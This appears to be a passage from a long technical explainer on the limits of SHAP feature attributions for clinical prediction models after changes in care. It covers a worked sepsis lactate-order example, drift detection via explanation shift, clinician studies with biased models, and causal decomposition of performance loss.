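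|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, patients from before the protocol | 47% | 10% | +37 points |
| Frozen model, patients from after the protocol | 47% | 31% | +16 points |
| Actual sepsis rates after the protocol | 15% | 10% | +5 points |

The model's prediction for this patient is correctly given as 37 above its average prediction for the old patients. Before the protocol, the +37 also matched the real excess risk. The test may now have been ordered as routine screening, but a doctor who sees the value might think that a colleague was worried enough to order it, and that the order is strong evidence of sepsis.

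The value of +16 correctly compares the same prediction with the model's average for current patients. A doctor could easily mistake it for the extra risk that an order signals under the new protocol, which is only 5 points. Comparing with this average is also misleading for untested patients, whose missing order gets −28 points although their actual risk is only about 9 points below average.

The drop from +37 to +16 might look like a partial correction for the new protocol. It happens only because orders have become more common. If q is the share of reference patients with an order, the attribution for a patient with an order is

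(1 − q) × (47% − 2.4%)

The order's attribution is 37 points when 17% of reference patients were tested and 16 points when 63.5% were. If the hospital tested everyone and used current patients as the reference, the attribution would be zero. The model would still predict a 47% risk for every patient when only 10% had sepsis, but an engineer who looked for the fault among the features with the highest attributions would not find it.

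The same limit appears in the earlier example of 310 orders per 1,000 patients, where either sepsis had become more common or staff were testing more patients without it. With current patients as the reference, the order's attribution is +31 points in both cases, but the actual excess risk is 47 points in the first case and 16 in the second.

If the hospital retrained the model on records from after the protocol, the attribution against current patients would be the correct +5, because it would then explain a model fitted to current care.

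### Patients who could not exist

The most common form of SHAP replaces the features it leaves out with values from reference patients, without checking whether the resulting combination makes sense. For example, if a sepsis model uses both the lactate order and the lactate result, the software may measure the effect of the order by keeping a patient's result of 4 and copying "no order" from a reference patient. No patient in the training data has a result without an order, so the data don't constrain the model's prediction for this combination, but the prediction still counts towards the explanation.

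*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) shows how much impossible combinations of features can change an attribution, using a loan model that includes both age and "life stage". Each age belongs to exactly one life stage. To explain the rejection of a 35-year-old, SHAP combined the applicant's age with the life stage "older", taken from a 63-year-old, and ranked life stage as the main reason, with an attribution of +0.23. When the researchers allowed only possible combinations, life stage got zero and age ranked first. They calculated both versions exactly, so the difference came from the impossible combinations.

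RelShap finds such rules in a database's structure and data. In tests where the researchers knew the dominant feature, RelShap identified it and three other methods did not. The method should suit hospital records, where rules relate many of the fields, but those rules can change. If a hospital starts to import results from outside laboratories, the rule that every result has a local order no longer holds, and someone has to update it.

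### Credit that moves between correlated features

The conditional Shapley value is another way to avoid impossible patients. It fills in missing features from reference patients who resemble the patient in the features already revealed, whereas the marginal, or interventional, Shapley value fills them in independently of those features.

The conditional version divides credit among correlated features. Suppose a risk score adds 3 points for each standard deviation of lactate above average and 1 point for each standard deviation of breathing rate. A patient is one standard deviation above average in both, so the score is 4 points above average. If the two features have a straight-line relationship with correlation ρ, the conditional attributions for this patient are

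lactate: 3 − ρ  breathing rate: 1 + ρ

With a correlation of 0.2, lactate gets 2.8 points and breathing rate gets 1.2. If the hospital begins to test a wider range of patients and the correlation rises to 0.8, they get 2.2 and 1.8. Breathing rate now looks 50% more important, although its weight in the model, the patient's readings and the total score are the same. The average and spread of each feature could also be unchanged, so checking each feature separately would not detect the shift.

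The marginal version gives attributions of 3 and 1 in both periods. It is more stable here because it ignores the correlation between the features, but ignoring the correlation also produces combinations of values that no patient could have.

### Features that only cancel noise

A feature can get a large attribution even if it has no link with the disease. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example. One feature is a signal plus noise, and the other is the noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best model gives them weights of 1 and −1. The weights are the same size, even though only the first feature is linked to the signal. Statisticians call the noise feature a suppressor. Age was a suppressor in the earlier example, where the disease was linked to blood pressure but not to age.

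Suppose a blood pressure monitor reads 10 units too high, and the hospital records this error when it checks its equipment. The model subtracts the error from the reading, so it correctly treats a reading of 150 as 140. If the average error among the reference patients is zero, the monitor's error gets an attribution of −10 units. A doctor might take this to mean that something about the patient lowers the risk, when it only reflects the correction to the reading.

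The hospital then buys monitors that correct their own errors, but the record still lists the old error of 10. The monitor now shows the correct value, 140, and the model subtracts another 10 and uses 130. The attribution for the error is still −10, even though the subtraction that used to correct the reading now makes it 10 too low.

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement that a feature should get a non-zero attribution only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. This would exclude suppressors, but many popular methods fail the requirement, including both main versions of SHAP. The usual test of an explanation is to remove a highly ranked feature and check whether accuracy falls. This test doesn't detect suppressors. Removing the monitor's error, for example, would make the old model less accurate, so the error would seem important. Simple models have the same problem,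 since a linear regression can give a feature a weight only to cancel noise.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that attribution methods don't distinguish suppressors from confounders, which affect both a feature and the outcome. Suppose "scanner type" ranks high in an explanation of an X-ray model. The attribution alone can't show why. The model may be using scanner type as a shortcut, because one scanner serves the emergency department, where fractures are common, or it may be correcting for one scanner's darker images. Removing scanner type could make the model more reliable in a new hospital in the first case, but would make it worse in the second.

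### When distant patients change the explanation

SHAP compares each patient with the whole reference group, so a change among very different patients can alter that patient's explanation. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VARSHAP*, using artificial data on three groups of patients and two measurements. In one dataset, both measurements raised the outcome in all three groups. In the other, they changed this relationship in one group only. They then explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of one of the two unchanged groups.

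SHAP gave the second measurement a positive value in the first dataset and a negative one in the second. The result was similar whether the researchers used neural networks or the exact formulas that generated the data. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reference patients, because the model also differed between the datasets. But it shows that a change in the model's predictions for very different patients can alter one patient's explanation, even when the predictions for that patient and similar ones stay the same.

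The proposed alternative, VARSHAP, makes small changes to the patient's values and measures how much each feature contributes to the variation in the prediction. Its attributions barely changed in this test. But for a linear model, they depend on the square of each weight, so they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk. VARSHAP doesn't use current outcomes either, so it can't show that an order no longer helps predict the outcome.

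Gajewski and colleagues regard it as a flaw that SHAP's explanation for one patient depends on very different patients. That seems fair if a doctor wants to know how the model behaves for patients like this one. But an explanation of why this patient's risk is higher than the hospital average has to depend on all the hospital's patients.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether the marginal or the conditional version is correct. Supporters of the marginal version call it true to the model because it assigns zero attribution to features the model doesn't use, while others prefer the conditional version as true to the data because it accounts for correlations between features among patients. In 2020, Chen and colleagues used two experiments to support their argument that the choice depends on the attribution's purpose.

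In the first experiment, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by the marginal or the conditional version, then replaced up to ten of the top features with their average values. Using the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much more, so it was the better guide to changing the model's output. In the second experiment, they used gene activity from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes, because the model had picked only some genes from each correlated group.

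In *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context*, Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) consider both labels misleading. Their example is a model that adds a cholesterol measure and a blood sugar measure with equal weights. If a patient has a value of 0 for both, and the averages are 0.5 for cholesterol and 1.5 for blood sugar, the marginal attributions are −0.5 and −1.5. The model treats the two measures identically, so the difference comes entirely from the other patients' values. The conditional version also explains the model's predictions, so it can't be true to the data if the model has learned the data badly.

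They recommend that clinicians first decide what they want to know. The marginal value shows how much the prediction would change, on average, if random patients who had already been given some of this patient's other values were also given this patient's value of the feature. The conditional value compares the average prediction for real patients who share a set of characteristics with this patient with the average for those who also share the feature in question.

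The choice between the two versions can hide a serious fault in the model. In another of their examples, a model recommends surgery to all men and no women, and men are also more likely to be medically eligible. The marginal version attributes the recommendations entirely to sex, while the conditional version attributes them partly to eligibility, which the model never uses, and so makes the model look fairer than it is. The marginal version can also hide the model's use of sex. If the model recommends surgery only to eligible men and all the reference patients are men, the marginal version gives sex an attribution of zero.

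The dispute was still unresolved in July 2026. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that the two versions agree in general only when the features are independent. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind published attributions. If a hospital suspects its model relies on an outdated signal, the marginal version with a varied reference group seems the better choice, because it gives no credit to features the model ignores. But the "data" in this dispute are patients' features. Neither version uses patients' current outcomes, so choosing between them does not correct the frozen lactate model.

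### Different reasons on different runs

Exact Shapley values require a calculation for every possible set of features. A model with 30 features has more than a billion sets, so SHAP often relies on random samples, including a sample of reference patients. Suppose the software calculates the attribution for a lactate order using 50 random patients from before the protocol. On average, 8.5 of them have an order. If the sample contains 6, the order gets +39 points, and if it contains 11, it gets +35. Two features whose true attributions differ by less than those 4 points can easily swap ranks.

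Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this variation in datasets on diabetes, credit and income, using six types of model. They separately varied the random choices in training and in the explanation. For diabetes (392 people) and credit (988 people), most of the disagreement between explanations came from retraining the model. For income (45,960 people), the models were fairly stable, and most of the disagreement came from SHAP's own sampling.

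The attributions often changed little in size but a lot in rank. In the diabetes data, the features ranked third to fifth had nearly equal attributions, so a small random difference was enough to reorder them. This matters because a clinician usually sees a short list of top reasons. In one credit example, two runs on the same applicant and model shared no top-three features.

Explanations could be unstable even when the model's prediction was confident. Hwang and colleagues looked separately at predictions above 90% or below 10%. Attributions for these predictions varied less in absolute terms, but they were also smaller, so the top features still changed rank. The lists of top features often disagreed about as much as the randomised rankings used for comparison.

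After a change in care, this instability can mislead both doctors and hospitals. A doctor who sees new reasons on Tuesday may think the patient has changed since Monday, when only the random sample has. A hospital that retrains its model may take a new ranking as evidence that the disease now behaves differently. Reusing the same reference sample makes the list more repeatable but doesn't make the sample more representative. A larger sample reduces the random error, but not the error from an outdated model.

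### What a faithful explanation is good for

SHAP is still useful. In the lactate example, +37 accurately describes the model, and a reader can see from it that the model relies on a test order. In *Semantic match*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023) defend attributions for this kind of data. If software highlights part of an X-ray, a doctor can't be sure which aspect of the image the model responded to, but if it highlights systolic blood pressure, the doctor knows which fact is meant and can judge whether it deserves the weight. If the pressure is high only because of a drug the patient is taking, the doctor can discount it.

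The same defence applies to the lactate order if the clinician knows about the protocol. A nurse who sees "lactate ordered" as the main reason, and knows that the ward now tests everyone, has good reason to distrust the score. But the label hasn't changed, and a newcomer or a visiting doctor may not know that its meaning has. Even the nurse can't tell from the attribution that the risk should be 15% instead of 47%, because working that out requires data on current outcomes.

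It is also uncertain how often staff would use an explanation this way. Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which explanations did not help people and AI systems perform better together. In one, people tended to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A plausible list of reasons could therefore make staff trust an outdated score more.

### An attribution does not identify a cause or a treatment

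Even a faithful explanation of an up-to-date model doesn't show a doctor what to treat. Deleting the lactate order from the record would lower the frozen model's prediction from 47% to 2.4%, but it wouldn't help the patient. Sarpong and Commey describe mistaking attributions for causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. The word "interventional" adds to this confusion because it refers here to changing the model's inputs rather than treating the patient.

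Some clinical studies now explicitly warn against reading feature importance as causal. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, which predicts live births after fertility treatment, gives high importance to embryo quality and the woman's age. It cautions that this is not evidence that changing such a variable would change the chance of a birth, because the data are observational and several predictors are correlated.

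The way clinicians write notes can make a harmful condition look protective. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, more severe anxiety and self-harm predicted less severe suicidal thoughts. The study's explanation is that clinicians probably emphasise some symptoms over others when they write about patients with several problems. It would be dangerous to conclude that anxiety protects these patients. If the clinic introduced a standard form covering every symptom, the pattern might disappear, but a model that wasn't retrained would keep using it.

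Ter-Minassian and colleagues argue that a doctor who has to justify a decision needs a causal explanation. They suggest versions of the Shapley value that add known causes to the calculation before their effects. These versions require a causal graph, and a wrong graph can produce a false explanation. A graph drawn before the lactate protocol would show illness leading to suspicion and suspicion leading to a test, but most patients are no longer tested for that reason. These versions also divide up a single predicted risk, so they can't supply the risks with and without treatment that a doctor needs.

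## Can explanations warn of a failing model?

Feature attributions can show a hospital that its patients or records have changed in ways that affect a model's output, but not that the output has become wrong. Monitoring software can follow attributions across thousands of patients, or a clinician can read them for each patient to decide whether to trust the score. In a retrospective study of COVID-19, attributions reflected the change in patients, but so did simpler statistics. In a randomised study, clinicians who read explanations of a biased model made almost as many mistakes as those who saw no explanations.

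### An admissions model during COVID-19

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, studied 82,402 adult visits to Southampton General Hospital's emergency department between April 2019 and April 2020. Their model, built from many decision trees, used age, mode of arrival, complaint, vital signs and past diagnoses to predict at triage whether a patient would be admitted. They trained it on the first 40,309 visits, then tested it unchanged on 37,367 visits from before the pandemic and 4,726 from its first weeks.

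The AUROC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it. Average precision, which averages the positive predictive value over all thresholds, rose in the same period because a larger share of patients needed admission. With the threshold set to catch 75% of admissions, the model raised more false alarms than before.

For each patient, the researchers divided each feature's absolute SHAP value by the sum of that patient's absolute SHAP values to get the feature's share of the explanation. They then averaged the shares by week. With the pandemic, shares rose most for breathing rate, mode of arrival and the "triage discriminator" (a field that adds detail to the complaint), and fell most for the two complaint fields and the number of other illnesses.

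These changes have plausible causes. Fewer people walked in, so a larger share of patients came by ambulance. Staff recorded vital signs more often because they used them to assess the risk of COVID-19. The record system had no category for COVID-19 at first, so staff chose vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and entered specific signs, such as low blood oxygen, in the discriminator.

### Why a larger share does not mean a better predictor

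The model was not trained on outcomes from the pandemic, and its handling of any given breathing rate did not change, so the shares could change only because the inputs did. Duckworth and colleagues therefore go too far when they interpret a higher share as a sign that the feature was "proportionally more predictive" that week.

Suppose a frozen model adds 0.1 to a patient's log odds of admission for each breath per minute above average, and a typical patient is 2 breaths above average. Breathing rate then contributes 0.2. If the other features contribute 1.0 in total, its share is 0.2/1.2, or 17%. If a wave of chest infections raises the typical patient to 6 breaths above average, the share rises to 0.6/1.6, or 38%. This would happen even if doctors had stopped considering breathing rate when deciding whom to admit.

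Shares must also add up to 100%, so one can rise because the other features contribute less. If complaints become so vague that the other features contribute only 0.5, the share of breathing rate rises from 17% to 29% although patients breathe as before. This can't be the whole explanation in Southampton, where the raw average SHAP values of the vital signs also rose.

A feature's share can even rise because the model relies on it when it shouldn't. If nurses used to record vital signs mainly for patients who looked ill, the model may have learned to treat a recorded value as a bad sign. If nurses then recorded vital signs for more patients, both the feature's share and the number of false alarms would rise. The study found both increases but did not test whether they were connected.

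Duckworth and colleagues also suggest combining attributions with outcomes. They take a fall in performance with unchanged attribution shares as direct evidence of concept shift, though they acknowledge that their method can't formally detect it. This pattern is a reasonable first reason to suspect concept shift, but it can have other causes. Suppose patients become more alike, so that every feature is half as far from its average as before. In a linear model, every contribution halves and the shares stay the same. The AUROC falls because similar patients are harder to rank, even though the risk given the features hasn't changed.

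Shares are better than charts of the raw inputs at drawing attention to changes that affect the model, because a big change in a feature it barely uses hardly moves them. Whether they give an earlier warning is less clear. Some shares were already moving in March 2020, before the AUROC had measurably fallen, but so were simple counts of walk-in patients. The share of breathing rate also peaked from December 2019, perhaps because of seasonal flu, while the model was performing normally. The researchers see such peaks as a possible early sign of an outbreak, but this one would have been a false alarm if used as a signal to retrain the model.

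### A second model that compares explanations

Weekly averages of single features can miss a change in how features combine. Mougan and colleagues therefore compare whole explanations, using a method they call an explanation shift detector:

1. Train the prediction model on past patients and keep it fixed.
2. Calculate attributions for other patients from the same period.
3. Calculate attributions for new patients with the same model.
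4. Label each patient's list of attributions "old" or "new", and train a second model to tell the two apart.
5. Test the second model on lists it has not seen. An AUROC near 0.5 means that it can't distinguish the periods, while a higher value means that the explanations have shifted.
6. Check which features the second model uses to tell them apart.

In one simulated example, two features have the same distributions in both periods, but the correlation between them rises from 0 to 0.2, as if fever and a fast pulse were each as common as before but occurred together more often. The outcome is the product of the two features plus a little noise. Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 cases from each period and ran a standard test for a difference in distribution. The test found no significant difference in the features themselves (p = 0.33 and 0.60) but did find one in their SHAP values (p = 3.9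 × 10⁻¹⁵³ and 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸). The SHAP values differ because the model predicts the product, which is positive more often when high values coincide.

However, testing one feature at a time is a weak baseline. In the same paper, tests on the model's predictions also detected the shift, as did a classifier that used all the raw features together. Attributions also show which features are behind the shift, and changes in features the model doesn't use don't affect them. Such changes can cause false alarms in tests on inputs.

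Attributions can also reveal a change that doesn't show up in the predictions. If a ward's patients become older but less severely ill, the two changes may cancel out and leave the same spread of predicted risks. The attributions would still shift, with age contributing more and severity less.

The claims for the method have narrowed over time. In a 2022 workshop abstract, Mougan and colleagues presented explanation shift as a potentially better indicator of changes in predictive performance than existing techniques. In their 2023 preprint, they say that the method can't predict a loss of performance, and in the version published in 2025 they describe it as an indicator of changes in the model's behaviour. The preprint's test on real data did not involve health care. They trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict long commutes, then applied the detector to 2018 data from other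 parts of the United States. The explanations differed most in Puerto Rico, mainly because of citizenship status.

In the lactate example, when the protocol raises orders from 170 to 635 per 1,000 patients, the detector's AUROC would be 0.73, a clear alarm. In the variation with 310 orders per 1,000, it would be 0.57 both if sepsis had become more common, making the model's risk for tested patients too low, and if staff were testing more patients without sepsis, making the risk too high. Staff could not tell from the AUROC which had happened. In the treatment example, where only the death rate changes, the AUROC would stay at 0.5, so there would be no alarm.

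### Comparing models retrained on successive periods

Attributions can reveal a changed link between features and outcome if a second model is trained on recent outcomes. Mougan Navarro simulated such a change and compared a pair of models with swapped effects. The distributions of the features, outcomes and predictions looked the same in both periods, and only the SHAP values differed.

In the lactate example, the order's attribution is +37 points in the old model and +11 in a model retrained after the protocol, with pre-protocol patients as the reference for both.

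Retrained models also differ by chance. Suppose a hospital trains two lactate models on separate groups of 1,000 patients, with no change in care between them. The attributions for the order would differ by more than 9 points in about 1 in 20 such pairs. A drop of 26 points is much larger than that. But in a model with 50 features, two or three would be expected to cross their own 5% limit by chance, and someone looking for a change could easily find an explanation for each.

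In *Prediction of Early Hospital Admission (≤24 Hours) After Stroke Using Machine Learning*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of features varied within a single period. They used the records of 821 Chinese stroke patients from 2019 to 2022 to predict who had reached hospital within a day of the first symptoms. They fitted a regression that discards weak features, repeating the fit five times and leaving out a different fifth of the patients each time. It kept 47 features on average. When they compared two fits, an average of 58% of the features kept in either were kept in both. For two sets of 47, that is about 35 shared features.

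Any two of these runs shared three quarters of their patients, so models trained on separate years would probably agree even less. The study measured which features the regression kept, not their SHAP values, but a feature dropped from the model loses its attribution.

A hospital can estimate this noise by retraining its model several times on random samples from one period. It can then check whether attributions differ more between periods than within one. But the comparison requires outcomes for recent patients, and a hospital that has them can check directly whether the predicted risks are still accurate. Comparing retrained models is therefore more useful for finding what changed than for early warning.

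### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

A clinician who reads an explanation may know things that monitoring software doesn't record, for example that the ward now tests everyone. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study of whether explanations help clinicians recognise a bad model. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 American states. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease was to be a cause.

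Each clinician judged two cases without a model and six with a model's predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six cases, and a systematically biased model made them for the other three. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Without a model, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
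|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Clinicians got about 73% of diagnoses right on their own, 62% with the biased model, and 64% when they also saw its explanations. The gain from the explanations, 2.3 points before rounding, could be due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations may have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy or lowered accuracy slightly further.

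The explanations did reveal the bias by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan. The study did not test whether clinicians find a named feature, such as "lactate ordered", easier to judge than a highlighted area of an X-ray. They might, but a lactate order is also a more believable reason to suspect sepsis than bone density is to suspect pneumonia, so clinicians may be less likely to question it when it is misleading.

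Some other studies report that explanations help. One of them, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), included only cases in which the advice was correct. Anything that persuades people to follow the advice will raise their accuracy in such a test, so the result doesn't show that explanations help people reject bad advice.

A 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the prediction, brought it to 88.5%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

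### Finding a fault that nobody has described

Explanations are even less useful if they don't show the fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built image models with known faults and tested whether explanations would reveal them. For one model, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, so the model learned to recognise this group by the tag. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

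The heat maps highlighted the tag on X-rays that contained it. But someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one, and the maps for those X-rays gave no clear sign of a fault. The blurred background was hard to detect from the maps even on images that had it.

The maps also raised false alarms. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, scoring an identical map as 1. For hand X-rays with a tag, maps from the faulty model scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. Maps from a sound model, which didn't rely on the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61.

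In the second part of the study, 200 people judged models that identify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. All participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants that models might rely on irrelevant signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
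|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Among participants who received no warning, those who saw explanations viewed the faulty model less favourably than those who saw none, but they did not clearly reject it. Only the group given both a warning and the ranking of named concepts clearly rejected it. The ranking requires someone to name the suspicious concept in advance, so it is of little use against a fault nobody has thought of. The participants were judging pictures of dogs, so the results are only a rough guide to how clinicians would judge a list of clinical features.

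Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found that explanations contain more information about such faults than people can see. For each type of fault, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on images of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether the model was faulty, and tested it on explanations from models it had not seen. The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps, depending on the fault, and 80% to 89% of the time with lists of influential training images. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

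This partly contradicts Adebayo and colleagues, since the explanations contained the information even though people could not use it. A hospital would struggle to use it too, because the classifier learned from many models that already had the fault. Cardozo and colleagues don't show that the classifier would find a fault it had no examples of.

### When explanations have exposed a fault

Explanations have helped developers find faults before a model goes into use. *Supporting long-term condition management* (2024) describes a model that predicts readmission within 90 days. Its developers reviewed the SHAP values with a clinical team, who were surprised that a long hospital stay for a respiratory problem in the previous year appeared to lower the risk. The developers found that they had counted the 90 days from admission instead of discharge. Patients still in hospital after 90 days could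 not be readmitted in that period, so the model had learned to associate long stays with low risk.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicts death in intensive care. A closer look at the model showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. If the pattern of visits changed, the model could misjudge patients' chances of survival, and staff might act too slowly or take unnecessary action. The explanation can't show when that happens, but it gives the hospital a reason to watch for it.

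In both cases, the feature looked odd to someone with medical knowledge. A lactate order wouldn't look odd, because before the protocol it was reasonable to suspect sepsis in a patient who had one. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a 2025 checklist for evaluating explanations, recommends comparing the main reasons behind correct and incorrect predictions, but warns that they may overlap. In the lactate example, they overlap completely because the order is the reason behind every alert.

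## Which change caused a loss of performance?

A hospital that has recent outcomes can measure how much performance its model has lost, and then divide that loss among changes in its data, such as an older population or a new testing protocol. The loss is measured across all patients, whereas a feature attribution concerns one patient's prediction.

Most of the methods need a performance measure that has a value for each patient, such as the Brier score. The AUROC doesn't qualify because it compares pairs of patients. The Brier score is the average of (predicted risk − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. In the lactate example, the frozen model's Brier score rises from 0.062 to 0.151 after the protocol. A model that gave everyone a 10% risk would score 0.09 in both periods.

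### Changing one thing at a time

The most convincing way to divide a loss of performance among its possible causes is to hold one cause fixed while another changes. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used this approach on a model that predicts which patients at the University of Michigan's hospital will catch *C. difficile*, a bowel infection. On stored records from 2019–2020, the model had a Brier score of 0.163 and an AUROC of 0.778. When it ran live on 26,864 hospital stays between July 2020 and June 2021, with its scores hidden from staff, the Brier score rose to 0.189 and the AUROC fell to 0.767.

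A year had passed, and the data source had changed. The model now used a live feed with a delay of up to eight hours instead of a research database, whose records are more processed but arrive a day to a week late. The researchers later extracted the 2020–2021 patients from the research database as well. This let them isolate the effect of the data source by comparing the two versions of that year, and the effect of time by comparing the two years within the research database. Most of the performance gap came from the data source, even though 2020–2021 fell during the COVID-19 pandemic.

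A hospital can rarely do this for other causes, because it can't treat last year's patients again under this year's protocol. It has to estimate what the model's performance would have been if only one thing had changed.

### Switching the changes on one by one

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, do this in four steps:

1. Draw a causal graph of the variables. The graph splits the joint distribution into factors, one for each variable given its direct causes.
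2. Treat each factor as a switch that can be set to "old" or "new".
3. Estimate the model's loss for every combination of settings by reweighting the old patients. A patient's weight is the new probability divided by the old one, multiplied over all the factors set to "new". When there are many features, classifiers trained to tell old records from new ones supply these ratios.
4. Average the effect of each switch over all the orders in which someone could flip them. This is the Shapley formula again, with changes in the data as the participants instead of features.

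The shares always add up to the total change in performance. A factor that stayed the same gets zero, and a change that improved performance gets a share with the opposite sign.

Suppose an investigator applies this to the lactate example and splits the data into the inputs, P(X), and the risk given the inputs, P(Y|X). To estimate the loss with new inputs and the old risk, each old patient with an order counts 3.7 times (63.5% / 17%) and each patient without one counts 0.44 times (36.5% / 83%). The four combinations are:

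| Share of patients with an order | Risk of sepsis given the order | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.062 |
| New | Old | 0.167 |
| Old | New | 0.050 |
| New | New | 0.151 |

Changing the inputs adds 0.105 if it comes first and 0.101 if it comes second, so its average contribution is +0.103. The average contribution of changing the relation is −0.014. The investigator would conclude that the mix of patients caused the whole loss and that the change in what an order means helped slightly.

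The share is negative because a prediction of 47% has a slightly lower average squared error when the true risk is 15% (about 0.23) than when it is 47% (about 0.25). The two values are close because the prediction is off by about 0.5 whether or not the patient has sepsis. The Brier score rises mainly because many more patients now get this uninformative prediction. If only the inputs had changed, the score would have been even worse, at 0.167, but every predicted risk would still have been correct.

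Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts death in intensive care. They trained the model on patients from four hospitals in the American Midwest and applied it to patients from four in the South. They had deliberately removed many older patients from the Midwestern training data to test whether the method would detect the change. The Brier score was 0.0366 higher in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older Midwestern patients and retraining the model reduced the gap by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the Southern patients, of whom they used only 250, or on both groups together.

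*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the approach to models that outline lesions on brain scans. It separates the effect of using a different scanner from the effect of differences in how radiologists mark lesions.

### The same loss, split the other way

The lactate data can also be split into how common sepsis is, P(Y), and how often staff order the test for patients with and without sepsis, P(X|Y). Sepsis affects 10% of patients in both periods, so this split assigns zero to P(Y) and the whole +0.089 to the ordering protocol.

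| Assumed direction | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| The order comes before sepsis | Inputs, P(X): +0.103 | Risk given inputs, P(Y\|X): −0.014 |
| Sepsis leads to the order | Frequency of sepsis, P(Y): 0 | Ordering habits, P(X\|Y): +0.089 |

The second split can be broken down further by sepsis status. More orders for patients without sepsis raised the Brier score by 0.099, and more orders for patients with sepsis lowered it by 0.010. This matches what happened in the hospital, where a new protocol changed only who gets tested.

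Both rows use the same patients, model and scores, and the arithmetic is correct in both, so they differ only in the assumption about cause and effect. The second row is the better description here because ordering a lactate test doesn't cause sepsis, but we know that from medicine, not from these data. Zhang and colleagues note that observational data alone generally can't establish the direction of cause.

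The data can hint at which explanation is right. In one of their simulations, only the relation between input and outcome changed. The method attributed the whole loss to that relation when the graph was correct, but spread it over both factors when the arrow was reversed. An explanation with a single change is therefore more plausible than one with two changes that partly cancel out, as in the first row of the table. But hospitals sometimes change two things at once, so the simplest explanation can be wrong.

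Many clinical models use both causes and effects of the outcome as inputs. For these models, it doesn't fit to split the performance loss into changes in P(X) and P(Y|X), or into changes in P(Y) and P(X|Y), so the investigator needs a causal graph that places each variable separately. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* calls a change in what staff record a "clinical presence shift". This kind of shift is especially easy to misread because it alters both P(X) and P(Y|X) in the recorded data, so the first split would attribute the effect of one cause partly to each term.

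### Comparing patients common to both periods

A hospital can only tell whether a given kind of patient now has a different risk if it saw such patients in both periods. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore define a "shared" group, which gives most weight to kinds of patient that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new frequencies of a kind of patient, its weight in the shared group is proportional to

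p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

In practice, a classifier estimates how likely each patient is to come from the new period. An old patient counts for more the more they look like a new one, and the other way round. The total loss then splits into three parts:

- the change from old patients to the shared group, with the old outcomes
- the change from old to new outcomes within the shared group
- the change from the shared group to new patients, with the new outcomes

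The first part is large if the new period has more patients of a familiar kind for whom the model always performed poorly. The second is large if similar patients now have different outcomes in a way that worsens the model's performance. The third is large if the model performs poorly on kinds of patients who were rare or absent in the training data.

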